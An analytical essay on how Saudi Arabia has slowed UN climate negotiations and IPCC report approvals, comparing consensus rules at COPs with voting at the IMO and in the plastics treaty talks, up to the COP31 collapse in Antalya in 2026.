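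Saudi Arabia has done the same in the scientific talks. In March 2023, when governments were approving the summary of the IPCC's Synthesis Report, authors and delegates wanted to mention the obstacles to removing carbon dioxide from the air. The Saudi delegate replied that if they did, her country would require similar language about the feasibility of solar and other renewables elsewhere in the report, even though the obstacles to solar power don't depend on what the report says about carbon removal.

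### Response measures

The item Saudi Arabia most often wants in exchange is response measures, the heading under which OPEC sought compensation in the Kyoto years. The claim has a legal basis in the 1992 convention, which refers to developing countries that would bear a "disproportionate or abnormal burden" under it. Chemnick traces the Saudi demand for compensation to this wording. The Saudis can therefore say they are asking the other parties to honour the treaty.

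In the 1990s and early 2000s, Saudi Arabia asked for compensation for lost oil revenue. By the mid-2000s it was asking for help to diversify its economy, and it now mostly promotes carbon capture, carbon removal and hydrogen. Depledge and colleagues see these as new arguments for the same purpose, slowing the talks. Saudi negotiators may instead, or also, have dropped a claim no donor would pay for one with some chance of success, as ordinary bargainers do. However, Saudi Arabia did not withdraw response measures from the agenda when it changed its demands, and a delegation that only wanted better terms might have offered to withdraw them.

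Saudi delegates raise response measures under as many agenda items as they can. In Marrakesh in 2001, they and their OPEC allies got a reference to the "effects of response measures" into the decision on an IPCC report. They have also tried, so far without success, to bring the subject into the talks on loss and damage (help for countries that have already suffered climate harm). In their 2022 article *What's on the agenda?*, Jen Allan and Rishikesh Bhandary studied the agendas of the talks since 1995 and found that response measures was the fourth most discussed substantive issue, ahead of technology, adaptation and science.

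That ranking is striking for a subject little known outside the talks, but a place on an agenda is a rough measure of attention. It doesn't show how many hours delegates spent on the subject or whether the discussion delayed anything else. Saudi Arabia also isn't the only government with a reason to raise it, since some developing countries that export steel or cement use the same heading to complain about carbon tariffs. The ranking is better evidence that the Arab Group and its allies can keep an unpopular item on the agenda for decades than that the item has slowed the rest of the talks.

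### Adaptation aid

For most countries, adaptation means sea walls, drought-resistant crops and storm warning systems. Saudi negotiators also use the word for adapting an oil economy to lower demand for oil. They have insisted on discussing the two together, which has probably harmed poor countries more than any of the procedural arguments.

Rich governments were willing, up to a point, to pay for sea walls in Bangladesh, but not to compensate Saudi Arabia for unsold oil. As long as the texts joined the two claims, a donor could not easily fund one without accepting the other, and the money for vulnerable countries stalled. Saleemul Huq, who directed a climate research centre in Bangladesh and advised poor countries for many years, told Chemnick that the link "dogged" them. The parties partly undid it at Marrakesh in 2001, nine years after the convention, when they set up two funds through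 which donors could help poor countries without paying Saudi Arabia.

Donors also had their own reasons for paying slowly, and they continued to pay slowly after 2001, so the link can't explain all of the delay. But the episode is hard to reconcile with the Saudi claim to defend developing countries, because Saudi Arabia kept linking the two subjects when vulnerable countries, its fellow members of the G77, wanted them kept separate.

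The dispute came back when governments wrote the guidance for national pledges under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia backed "full scope" pledges, which would have to cover adaptation and finance as well as emission cuts. This position was popular because many developing countries had their own reasons for wanting adaptation in the pledges. According to Depledge and colleagues, it also made emissions a smaller part of the pledges and slowed agreement on the guidance, partly because hardly anyone else accepted the Saudi definition of adaptation.

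### Posts in the G77 and the bureaus

A country can also influence talks by helping to choose who leads a negotiating group. The chair of the G77 speaks for more than 130 developing countries, and Huq told Chemnick that Saudi Arabia had used its influence in OPEC to get OPEC members into the job. In 2000 and 2001, when governments were writing the detailed rules of the Kyoto Protocol, the G77 chairs were Nigeria and then Iran, both OPEC members.

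The dates fit Huq's account but don't prove it. The G77 chair rotates each year between Africa, Asia and Latin America, and each region has OPEC members, so some of them would have held the post without any plan. The small island states provide better evidence. They began speaking immediately after the chair in plenary sessions so they could correct what the chair had just said on their behalf, which suggests they had been misrepresented more than once.

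Bureaus are the committees of elected officers that help run a COP or an IPCC cycle. A Saudi official, Taha Zatari, was a vice-chair of the IPCC's working group on climate impacts during its last cycle. Regions nominate candidates for these posts, and many governments hold them. A seat gives a country early knowledge of schedules and drafts, but it is a sign of obstruction only if the holder uses it to obstruct. That is hard to check because bureau meetings are mostly closed.

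### Counting the acts

In his 2019 report *Where You Stand Depends on What You Sell*, Morten Flisnes identified 45 acts of obstruction by Saudi Arabia in climate talks from 2012 to 2018. He used accounts from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a neutral reporting service whose writers sit in the meetings. Most of the acts were demands for parallel progress, postponements, procedural blocks, or the repetition of a point already made.

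Forty-five acts in seven years is about six a year, which seems low for a delegation with this reputation. One reason is that the Bulletin's accounts cover only open meetings, and the hardest bargaining happens behind closed doors. Flisnes also counted only what Saudi Arabia did under its own name, and the delegation often acts through the Arab Group or the Like-Minded Developing Countries. Depledge and colleagues expect that a full count would be far higher. They are right, but the same is true of almost any active country, so showing that the Saudi total is unusual would require totals for other delegations.

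The acts also vary in severity. Flisnes points out that repeating a point may only slow a meeting and annoy people, while refusing to negotiate can stop an item completely. If one of the 45 acts blocked a decision for a year and the other 44 each wasted half an hour, the count would be a very poor measure of the damage.

The Climate Social Science Network's briefing *Climate Obstruction in the UNFCCC* (2025) sorts delegations' obstruction into 14 tactics, arranged roughly from the most open to the most subtle. The more open tactics include outright rejection and denying the credibility of the science. Manipulating the agenda and procedural delay fall in the middle. The subtler tactics include moving an issue to another forum and "perfectionism", which means refusing to act until the policy is faultless.

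Saudi Arabia has used at least half of these tactics, judging by the cases above and the scientific disputes below. The briefing never names Saudi Arabia, but its example of outright rejection is the argument that the convention is "not an energy treaty", which Depledge and colleagues attribute to Riyadh. Four of its 14 examples are explicitly about developed countries. One is their claim at COP29 that they had no fiscal room for more climate finance, made while many were raising military budgets.

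The list is useful for recognising a tactic as it happens, but much less useful for deciding who is an obstructor, because it covers nearly everything a negotiator can do. It includes both demanding a perfect text and settling for what seems politically feasible. The EU's refusal to endorse the cover decision at Antalya would count as outright rejection.

### Disputes over the science

Saudi delegates have fought over scientific findings for as long as they have over climate policy, and the disputes over science are easier to follow because the wording is public. The IPCC's summaries aren't binding, but once a finding is in one, it is hard to contest in the climate talks.

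In November 1995, governments met in Madrid to approve the summary of a report that would, for the first time, attribute part of the warming to people. Mohammad Al-Sabban of the Saudi petroleum ministry was the most vocal opponent of the sentence making that claim. Benjamin Santer, the American climate scientist who was lead author of the chapter behind it, recalls Al-Sabban telling him in front of the other governments that his job was to serve them and not to hold an independent opinion.

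Santer organised a meeting to resolve the objections, which went on all night, but the Saudis didn't come. The next day Al-Sabban raised the same objections in the plenary. By then other delegations that had shared his doubts had changed their minds, and he faced a footnote recording that his side alone opposed the finding. The Saudis gave in, and the summary reported a "discernible human influence on global climate".

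The Saudi delegation skipped the all-night meeting, although the lead author was there to answer its scientific doubts. Depledge and colleagues say that Saudi delegates have repeatedly skipped such meetings since then. This is about as close as the record comes to direct evidence of intention, because a delegation with real doubts would have had every reason to attend.

Bill Hare, a climate scientist who has followed the talks since the late 1980s, describes the Saudi plan as simply to "run the clock down". American lobbyists helped the Saudis in Madrid, most prominently Don Pearlman, a lawyer and former Reagan administration official whom *Der Spiegel* called "the high priest of the Carbon Club". Observers remember him proposing text to Saudi and other Arab delegates in corridors and hotel lobbies. According to Chemnick, Pearlman saw early on that the Saudi delegation would stick to fossil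 fuel interests more reliably than the US government. Private industry had plenty of expertise but no seat in the plenary and no government it could count on from one election to the next.

The countries that lost the argument in Madrid got another chance a few months later in the climate talks, where they didn't have to persuade a lead author. In 1996, the body that advises the COP on science considered a paragraph stating that the IPCC report "should be used as a basis for urgent action". OPEC members, led by Saudi Arabia, objected. The exasperated chair asked for a show of hands. Eleven countries opposed the paragraph and more than 100 supported it.

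At least nine-tenths of those who raised a hand supported the paragraph, so it would have passed easily under a two-thirds rule. Without a voting rule, the show of hands had no force, and the parties dropped the paragraph. They treated the next two IPCC reports similarly, in Marrakesh in 2001 and in Bali in 2007. In Marrakesh they agreed only after removing any mention of the report's "implications" and adding a reference to scientific uncertainties. After that, governments put less effort into strong endorsements, which left later delegations with less to block.

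### The 1.5°C report

At the Paris conference in 2015, governments asked the IPCC for a report comparing 1.5°C of warming with 2°C. Small island states had pushed hard for it. Governments considered it for approval in South Korea in October 2018.

Saudi Arabia asked for a general statement in the summary about gaps in the knowledge. Saint Lucia objected that the authors had surveyed 6,000 studies. The longest fight was over the Paris Agreement, which Saudi Arabia didn't want mentioned, although the conference that adopted the agreement had also requested the report. One paragraph compared countries' current pledges with what the 1.5°C limit would require. Only Saudi Arabia and Egypt opposed the reference to the pledges, which they said were outside the report's mandate. They also rejected the authors' alternative wording because readers could still tell that it was about the pledges.

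After hours of deadlock, Jim Skea, a co-chair of the working group on emission cuts, let the two countries record their opposition in the minutes. The published summary replaced the draft's official term with "nationally stated mitigation ambition". Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* (2018) reports that Saudi Arabia opposed the whole summary until the end and gave way when it was about to be the only country blocking it.

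The Saudi delegates gave way in Madrid in much the same position. This counts against Depledge and colleagues' claim that Saudi Arabia doesn't worry about its international reputation. Perhaps it worries a little, but a more practical explanation is that once the IPCC is ready to publish a sentence with a note that one country disagrees, objecting no longer keeps the sentence out and only embarrasses the objector. A chair in the climate talks usually has a harder choice, between overruling the objector, as Espinosa did, and losing the text.

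Two months later, at COP24 in Katowice, the parties had to decide how to acknowledge the same report. In diplomatic language, to "note" a document only acknowledges that it exists, while to "welcome" it implies approval. Nearly all the parties were ready to welcome the report, but Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused. The Saudi negotiator Ayman Shasly later explained that welcoming it would mean "we are giving legitimacy to some scientific report". The US State Department similarly said the word would denote endorsement. In the end, the conference welcomed the report's "timely completion" rather than the report itself.

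The Saudi refusal is odd, because Saudi Arabia had joined in approving the summary in October. The American refusal shows that a government with a privately owned oil industry can take the same position. But the United States took that position after a change of president, while the Saudi position in Katowice was recognisably the one Al-Sabban had taken 23 years earlier.

### The last IPCC cycle and the next one

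The IPCC finished its Sixth Assessment Report in 2023, after four long approval sessions. Depledge and colleagues counted the Saudi interventions in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of each session.

| Summary | Subject | Saudi interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group I | The physical science | 97 |
| Working Group II | Impacts and adaptation | 69 |
| Working Group III | Cutting emissions | 145 |
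| Synthesis Report | All three | 79 |

Saudi delegates spoke 390 times in total. India, the United States and China were also among the most vocal delegations, so speaking often doesn't distinguish Saudi Arabia, and some of the 390 will have been ordinary requests for clarity. But Saudi delegates spoke more than twice as often about cutting emissions as about the effects of climate change, although their country is hot, dry and short of groundwater. The comparison is rough because the sessions weren't equally long or contentious, but the pattern is what one would expect from an oil ministry.

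The delegation won some of these arguments. It got the authors to remove all references to fossil fuel emissions from the physical science summary, arguing that this working group considers emissions, not their sources. It also got the word "unabated" added to passages about fossil fuel infrastructure, which allows for plants that capture their carbon. It asked governments to delete an estimate that ending fossil fuel subsidies would cut emissions by 1 to 10% by 2030. The estimate stayed, but the paragraph gained a sentence about how removing subsidies can harm poorer people.

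That last point is correct, and economists make it too. Many of the Saudi requests look reasonable individually. For example, "is projected to" is more careful than "will" when describing a model's result. Together, though, the requests favor oil, because the delegation mostly asked for caution in statements that would hurt oil and argued against adding caveats to statements that would help it, such as those about the future of carbon capture.

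The delegation also opposed mentions of "net zero" and of rapid emission cuts as too prescriptive, although the Saudi government had its own net-zero pledge by then. Later, in the climate talks, the delegation opposed a sentence describing the finished report as the "most comprehensive and robust" assessment so far. The parties settled on "more comprehensive and robust than AR5", the previous report, a weaker claim because a new assessment would be expected to improve on the last one.

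Prothom Alo reports that at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya tried to delay the IPCC's next major reports. Dozens of countries in Europe, Africa and the Pacific want the reports out in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the review of governments' collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The stocktake happens every five years, so if the reports miss 2028, the first stocktake that could use them fully would be in 2033.

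Governments that favour a later date for the reports have argued in IPCC meetings that a tight schedule shuts out scientists and reviewers from developing countries, which have fewer people to read thousands of pages. India and Kenya may well be sincere. Kenya exports almost no oil and has little to gain from a weaker stocktake. But Saudi Arabia gains from the delay whatever its partners' motives. The parties didn't adopt the draft cover decision, which would have highlighted the reports' importance for the stocktake.

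### The Saudi defence

Saudi negotiators present their position as openness to all climate solutions rather than obstruction. Mohammad Ayoub, speaking for the Arab Group in Antalya, said that "climate change requires all solutions on the table" and that countries should choose among them according to their circumstances. On this view, the convention is about emissions, whatever their source, and a text that singles out oil and gas unfairly favors some solutions over others. If carbon capture became cheap and worked at large scale, the argument would be hard to answer, because a country could burn gas and still meet the temperature goals. Critics reply that carbon capture is costly and has not done much so far. Saudi Arabia could act on its stated position by accepting strict emission targets that leave the choice of technology open, but it has tended to oppose the targets too, and was among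 the last holdouts against the 1.5°C goal in Paris.

Saudi Arabia has defended its conduct over the science in a similar way. Two days after the standoff in Katowice, with the conference still under way, it said in a statement that the literature on the costs and benefits of holding warming to 1.5°C had gaps, and that it hoped a later report would fill them so that everyone could welcome it. There was indeed little research on 1.5°C when the IPCC began its work. But when the later, larger report arrived, the Saudi delegation objected that it contained too many gaps.

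There is also a fairness argument for Saudi Arabia's position. Rich countries burned most of the fuel and have broken many promises about finance, and treaty language recognises the burden on countries like Saudi Arabia. Swazo (2010) uses theories of distributive justice and Islamic principles of public benefit to examine the charge of obstruction after the Copenhagen summit. Even if a country is entitled to protect its income, it could still be stalling rather than negotiating in good faith. Justified mistrust of rich countries helps explain why other G77 members tolerate Saudi conduct that hurts them.

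### When objections amount to obstruction

Depledge (2008) argues in *Striving for No* that some negotiators attend talks to prevent an agreement, contrary to an assumption in the study of international relations that negotiators are looking for one. By her definition, a delegation engages in systematic obstruction when it uses obstructive tactics aggressively, sustains them over time, and applies them to the "general thrust of the negotiation process" and not just to one or two issues.

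The last condition in Depledge's definition matters most, because almost every government blocks something. The United States fought for decades against liability for climate damage, but it also negotiated for rules it wanted on reporting and carbon trading. Under Depledge's definition, that is hard bargaining on a particular issue. Saudi Arabia has objected to the voting rule, the agenda, the scientific reports, the temperature goal, the guidance for pledges, and workshops on shipping. It is hard to explain all of these objections by any single interest other than slowing the process.

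The evidence comes from a fairly small circle. Depledge wrote the 2008 article, co-wrote the 2023 paper and is one of Chemnick's main sources. Kari De Pryck, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, helps to lead the research group behind the 14 tactics. Many of the other sources are campaigners or scientists whom the Saudis opposed. But Luomi worked separately and also found that avoiding commitments was a pillar of the Saudi position, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin is neutral. The Saudis have explained what they did in Katowice and Antalya without contradicting the critics' account of events, though they disagree about the motive.

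Depledge ended her article by considering whether Saudi Arabia might be moving beyond obstruction. Al-Sarihi, in *Saudi Arabia and Climate Change*, proposes that it did, shifting from "systematic obstructionism" to "conditional acceptance". The kingdom's pledge before the Paris conference fits the second phrase. It offered to cut annual emissions by up to 130 million tonnes by 2030, on the condition that oil exports kept contributing strongly to its economy and that other countries' climate policies didn't impose an abnormal burden on it.

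The two descriptions are closer than they sound. Chemnick observes that the Saudis tend to hold out longer than most governments but seldom stop a text outright. They let through the Madrid sentence, the Paris Agreement and the summary in South Korea. Saudi Arabia's final decisions make it look like a reluctant participant that comes round, but the delays, and what had been removed from the texts by the time it accepted them, make it look like an obstructor. An exporter that values each year of delay loses little by giving way at the end.

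## What the obstruction achieved, with and without a voting rule

At COP28 in Dubai in December 2023, Saudi Arabia gave way on the subject it cares about most, and the parties agreed on "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". It was the first COP decision to call for a move away from oil and gas as well as coal. No COP since has repeated the phrase in its main decision, and in Antalya in November 2026 the argument over it left the parties without a main decision.

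### Dubai, Baku and Belém

OPEC tried to keep the phrase out of the Dubai text. On 6 December 2023, during the conference, its secretary general, Haitham Al Ghais, wrote to OPEC's members and allied producers, including Russia. He urged them to reject any text that "targets energy i.e. fossil fuels rather than emissions", and warned that the pressure on fossil fuels might reach a tipping point. Journalists had the letter within two days. Its argument is the one Saudi negotiators make in the meetings. The letter is unusually direct evidence that the producers tried to coordinate, but it doesn't show that the members did as he asked. One of them, the United Arab Emirates, was hosting the conference and needed an agreement.

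More than 100 countries wanted the parties to "phase out" fossil fuels. The conference president, Sultan Al Jaber, who also ran the Emirati national oil company, offered a draft that listed cuts in fossil fuel use among the actions countries "could" take. The EU, the United States and the small island states rejected it, and two days later everyone accepted "transitioning away".

The Saudis could accept the final wording. It "calls on" countries to contribute to a list of global efforts, and the item after the one on fossil fuels covers technologies including carbon capture. The words "in energy systems" exclude oil used to make plastics. Afterwards the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the agreement would not affect the kingdom's exports. Blocking it would also have humiliated a Gulf neighbour, which may have mattered as much as the wording.

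At COP29 in Baku in 2024, the parties were supposed to discuss how to follow up on Dubai. A Saudi official, Albara Tawfiq, said the Arab Group would not accept any text that targeted specific sectors, including fossil fuels. The conference dealt mostly with a new finance goal, which the parties set at $300 billion a year by 2035. Several governments refused to adopt the draft on following up Dubai because they found it too weak, and the parties postponed the subject until the next year. The same thing happened on a much larger scale at Antalya.

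By COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in 2025, the supporters wanted more than the phrase and asked for a "roadmap" for how the transition would happen. According to RELX's *COP30's Global 'Collective Effort'*, 20 ministers from more than 80 countries backed one. Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions* describes a second-week draft with three options for including a roadmap, and later drafts with none. Negotiators reported that Saudi Arabia and Russia, among others, would not accept a roadmap. The final decision does not mention fossil fuels directly.

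World Resources Institute's *COP30 outcomes next steps* attributes the loss of the roadmap to opposition from petrostates. RELX blames them only in part, because large blocs such as the EU made the roadmap a main aim only halfway through the conference. Both accounts are probably right, since Saudi Arabia has had the same objective for thirty years and the EU did not arrive with the roadmap as a priority.

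The Brazilian presidency then tried to get round the deadlock by offering to write two roadmaps itself, one on fossil fuels and one on deforestation, and report on them at COP31 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025*, 2025). Carbon Brief's *COP30 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Belém* describes the supporters accepting this as a compromise "outside the formal UN regime". They got their roadmap, but no government had agreed to it, and a year later that became an argument for leaving it out of the Antalya text.

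### Two accounts of Antalya

The final draft in Antalya did not name coal, oil or gas. It only "recalled" the entire Dubai decision, which includes the transition away from fossil fuels. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the draft did set ambitions for electricity to reach 35% of final energy use and for carbon capture to reach gigatonne levels, both by 2035. The Dubai decision had placed carbon capture next to the transition away from fossil fuels, as Goodfellow (2026) points out in *The COP We Need #7*, but the Antalya draft named only carbon capture.

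Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who ran the negotiations, described how this happened in remarks to Australia's national broadcaster, quoted by Goodfellow. He said Saudi Arabia had demanded the removal of any mention of fossil fuels ("these words must be out"), which the EU and its allies would not accept. The presidencies brought the EU and Saudi Arabia together on the Saturday but found no compromise. On the Sunday they put forward the text without any mention of fossil fuels.

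The EU, the UK, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize then rejected it. In the formal record, therefore, parties that wanted stronger action stopped the pact, and no oil producer needed to object. Al Ghais used this a few days later to argue that the text recalled Dubai in full and that oil producers had been willing to accept it.

Chatterjee and Kung describe the closed-door talks in an account for the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group that sympathises with developing countries. They write that on the evening of 21 November, the EU and some island states and least developed countries told the presidency that they would reject any outcome without the roadmap. The EU claimed that 130 countries supported this. But the Like-Minded Developing Countries, the Arab Group, the African Group, Grupo Sur and some other island states and least developed countries did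 not, in total more than 100 developing countries. Negotiators from several of these groups asked the presidency to keep out anything that lacked consensus, and one suggested that it could issue the roadmap as its own declaration instead.

The two numbers can't both be right. The climate convention has 197 member countries, so if more than 100 did not support the roadmap, no more than 96 did. The higher figure for the opponents is plausible on paper, since the African and Arab groups alone have 66 members, counting the ten countries in both only once. But a group's position doesn't show what each member wants, and some of the 54 governments in the African group may have been happy either way. The only related public count is the 80-odd countries in Belém. The EU's figure looks inflated, and Chatterjee and Kung, who rely on unnamed sources, probably overstate how firm the opposition was.

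The dispute over 130 countries is also about the roadmap, but the text that failed on Sunday left out even the phrase from Dubai, which all the parties, including Saudi Arabia, had agreed to. Judged against what governments had already accepted, Saudi Arabia was asking for a retreat, which the EU refused. If each COP instead starts afresh, the EU was asking for words that lacked consensus and threatening to walk out without them. I think the first view is more reasonable for the phrase and the second for the roadmap, which no COP had ever adopted.

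Restoring the two words might not have saved the pact. Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, a Marshall Islands negotiator, told Reuters she would sleep well because she had not signed an agreement that included carbon capture. Panama had sent a letter beforehand listing conditions, including a change in the voting rules. Developing countries were also angry about money. The presidency had removed a $120 billion target for adaptation finance, and the parties could not agree on a baseline for their earlier promise to triple it, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*.

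Two of the other items that failed were the extension of the programme on cutting emissions and the forum on response measures, the subject that Saudi Arabia raises most. Both go to a later session. One would expect parallel progress to produce this result, with neither side's item passing, although nobody has reported that anyone formally tied the two together. Saudi Arabia therefore lost something at Antalya, but the unfinished forum is a small loss compared with the gain of keeping fossil fuels out of the text.

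### A shipping agreement that governments could vote on

Many people concluded from Antalya that consensus lets a few exporters stop everyone else. One way to test this is to look at a forum where the same governments can lose a vote.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN body that governs shipping. It has 176 member states and usually seeks consensus, but it can vote. Amendments to its pollution treaty, MARPOL, need the support of two-thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting. In April 2025 its environment committee voted on the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. The framework passed by 63 to 16, with more than 20 abstentions. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates were among those voting against. The American delegation had walked out of the talks.

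The framework covers ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which account for over 85% of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). It sets two targets for how much greenhouse gas a ship may emit per unit of energy. In 2028 a ship would have to emit 17% less than the 2008 average to meet the full target and 4% less to meet the minimum. A ship that misses either target would have to buy "remedial units", which cost $380 a tonne for emissions above the minimum target and $100 a tonne for those between the two targets.

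Suppose a ship emits 40,000 tonnes a year and its fuel is exactly as dirty as the 2008 average. It is over the minimum by 4% of its emissions, or 1,600 tonnes, and the gap between the two targets is another 13%, or 5,200 tonnes. It would pay:

1,600 × $380 + 5,200 × $100 ≈ $1.13 million a year

That is about $28 for each tonne it emits, which is low by the standards of existing carbon markets. The charge would rise as the targets tightened, and the money would go into a fund for cleaner ships and poorer countries. Oil exporters probably cared less about the size of the first year's bill than about the precedent of a global body charging for the use of oil.

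The April 2025 vote approved the text, but governments still had to adopt it, and they met in London that October to do so. By then the Trump administration had threatened countries that supported it with port restrictions, extra fees, visa limits for crews and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Greece and Cyprus, which have large merchant fleets, abstained rather than voting with the rest of the EU.

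Adopting the framework needed a two-thirds majority, so opponents could have defeated it with just over a third of the votes. Instead they won a motion to adjourn, which was harder because it needed a simple majority. Supporters' share of the votes cast for or against fell from about 80% in April (63 of 79) to 46% in October (49 of 106). At least 14 governments that had voted for the framework in April did not vote to go ahead with it in October. Some may have wanted more time, but the threats are the most likely reason for so large a change.

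The producers then argued that the IMO should work more like the climate talks. Before the committee met in April 2026, the United States called on it to drop the framework entirely. Algeria, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait, Russia, Somalia and the United Arab Emirates insisted that any framework had to rest on consensus, according to The National Law Review (2026). They said that the existing one did not reflect the concerns of many members. Most of these governments had just won a majority vote, so they can't have objected to voting itself, but they had reason to expect that they might lose the next one.

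The framework survived that meeting, and the IMO scheduled a new attempt to adopt it for 4 December 2026. A working group met for five days in late November but produced no agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations there argued that a mandatory payment falls outside the relevant part of the MARPOL treaty. If they are right, redrafting would not make the charge acceptable. The vote did not take place, and the organisers gave the day reserved for it to the ordinary committee.

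The committee did approve a new outline as the basis for further talks. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline would replace the two targets with one, which would split into two at an unspecified later date. It also leaves the size of the cuts open. If the minimum target were kept, the ship in the example above would pay nothing on 5,200 of its 6,800 excess tonnes until the split.

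Shipowners would also get an "invest compliance option" that lets them invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief traces it to an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026) lists Japan and several Middle Eastern countries as backers of this kind of arrangement. A delegate told Carbon Brief that if shipowners choose the projects and expect a return on them, small island states will be the last to benefit. There is some case for direct investment, though. The head of Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, has pointed out that nobody has experience of running a worldwide carbon price, and the industry doubts that the IMO can manage such large sums.

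Under the 2025 version, ships would have started cutting emissions in 2028. They would now start in 2030 at the earliest, so the opponents have gained about two years and a weaker text to argue over. Tonga attached a statement to the draft complaining that it delays "the major fights til the next session".

The IMO case counts against the idea that consensus explains the producers' success, since they lost one vote, won the next and then avoided a third. Still, the voting rule made a difference. In April 2025 it let 63 governments approve a global charge on emissions over the objections of 16, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and the Emirates, which could not have happened at a COP. To defeat the charge at the adoption stage, the opponents needed more than a third of the votes. They had a fifth in April and probably couldn't have found the rest without US threats against the other side. Under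 consensus, Saudi Arabia and two or three allies could have blocked the charge.

### The plastics treaty

The talks on a plastics treaty are a different test of how much a voting rule matters, because governments had not yet settled how they would make decisions. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly agreed to negotiate a treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. Nearly all plastic is made from oil and gas, and oil producers expect it to sustain demand as cars switch to electricity. Saudi Aramco owns 70% of SABIC, one of the world's largest chemical companies.

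The draft rules of procedure for these talks allowed a two-thirds vote when consensus failed. At the second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and Iran were among the countries that objected, and the delegates spent about two of their five days on the dispute. They settled on a statement recording their disagreement, so any later call for a vote would have reopened the dispute over whether voting was allowed. Saudi Arabia had taken the same approach to the climate convention's voting rule in the 1990s.

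The main dispute in the plastics treaty talks was whether to limit production. In Busan, South Korea, in late 2024, more than 100 countries backed Panama's proposal for a target to cut production. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran and others wanted a treaty about waste, recycling and product design. Nobody called a vote, and the talks missed their deadline. They failed again in Geneva in August 2025, when the United States also urged other governments to reject limits on production. The chair resigned that autumn, and governments elected Julio Cordano of Chile to replace him at a one-day session in February 2026. Four years after agreeing to write a treaty, they still had no agreed text.

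The supporters in Busan may have had a two-thirds majority, but they did not try to hold a vote. A vote would have given them a treaty that the main plastic producers didn't join. Many of the 100 supporters also wanted to keep good relations with China, the largest producer, or were waiting to see what money would come with the treaty. Because the voting rule was unsettled, they also had a reason to avoid testing how firm their majority was.

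### Proposals to change the rule

After Antalya, governments that usually avoid the subject began to criticise consensus in public. National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* reports Bowen saying that the "fundamental root problem" was the decision to make COPs work by consensus only, and that changing this rule itself requires consensus. In its letter, Panama had asked for simple-majority voting where consensus is impossible. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes Panama's threat to object to, and so block, any decision that failed to reform the rules.

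Bowen is right about the rules of procedure but not about the convention. The parties can amend the convention by a three-quarters vote as a last resort, and in 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment to permit voting. If all 197 countries voted, it would need 148 votes, so 50 countries could block it. Even if it passed, three-quarters of the parties would have to ratify it, and it would bind only those that did. Saudi Arabia could decline to ratify it and then argue that decisions made by vote did not bind the country. The parties have not adopted the proposal.

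A chair can also overrule objectors, but they can then disrupt later talks. At COP18 in Doha in 2012, the president declared a package adopted over Russia's objection. The following June in Bonn, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine refused to accept an agenda that didn't include a discussion of how the parties make decisions, and one of the two main negotiating bodies lost the entire two-week session. The parties have had an agenda item on decision-making ever since, and it was among those they failed to finish in Antalya.

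Whether a voting rule would have produced a better result at Antalya depends on the disputed headcount. If 130 countries supported the roadmap, it would have passed by a simple majority but fallen just short of the 132 needed for two-thirds of all members. If Chatterjee and Kung are right, it would probably have failed under either rule. Abstentions don't count in most UN votes, which would help the supporters, since governments that didn't care enough to vote would no longer be an obstacle. But countries might also vote differently once their votes mattered, as at least 14 did at the IMO.

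Rich countries also have reason to be wary of a voting rule. The G77 has about 134 members, roughly 68% of the parties to the convention, so a united G77 could pass a finance decision by two-thirds with every donor opposed. The donors would not have to pay, because a COP can't make a parliament appropriate money, but they would have to explain every year why they hadn't. I suspect this is one reason why governments that complain about Saudi vetoes have done so little about the rule. A supermajority rule that excluded finance decisions would suit Europe very well, so the G77 would be unlikely to accept it.

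Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, has defended consensus by saying that it produced the Paris Agreement, which he credits with lowering projected end-of-century warming from almost 5°C to 2.6°C. Cheap solar panels and batteries must account for some of that drop. His better argument is that a rule every country accepts keeps them all in the negotiations. The changes he announced in December 2026 do not alter the consensus rule. *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the secretariat will advise the presidencies more closely, work on obstacles all year round and pay more attention to whether countries keep their existing promises. Stiell added that it would support requests for "further evolution of the process".

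### Acting without the producers

The other response is to stop seeking everyone's agreement. Colombia and the Netherlands planned a first conference on moving away from fossil fuels for April 2026, and the initiative that grew out of Belém is named after the Colombian city of Santa Marta. Hindustan Times' *'COP-llapse' in Turkey* predicts more side agreements like these. Carbon Brief reports that around 80 countries signed up in Antalya to the target of 35% electricity by 2035, even though the pact containing it failed.

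An oil exporter can veto a global climate agreement, but a coalition of importers can still do real damage to its income by cutting their own oil use, for example through a switch to electric cars in Europe and China. If the members burn 40% of the world's oil and cut their use by a quarter, world demand falls by 10% before prices adjust. Prices then fall, which leads drivers elsewhere to burn somewhat more and cancels part of the climate benefit. The lower price also reduces what Saudi Arabia earns on every barrel, including those it sells outside the coalition.

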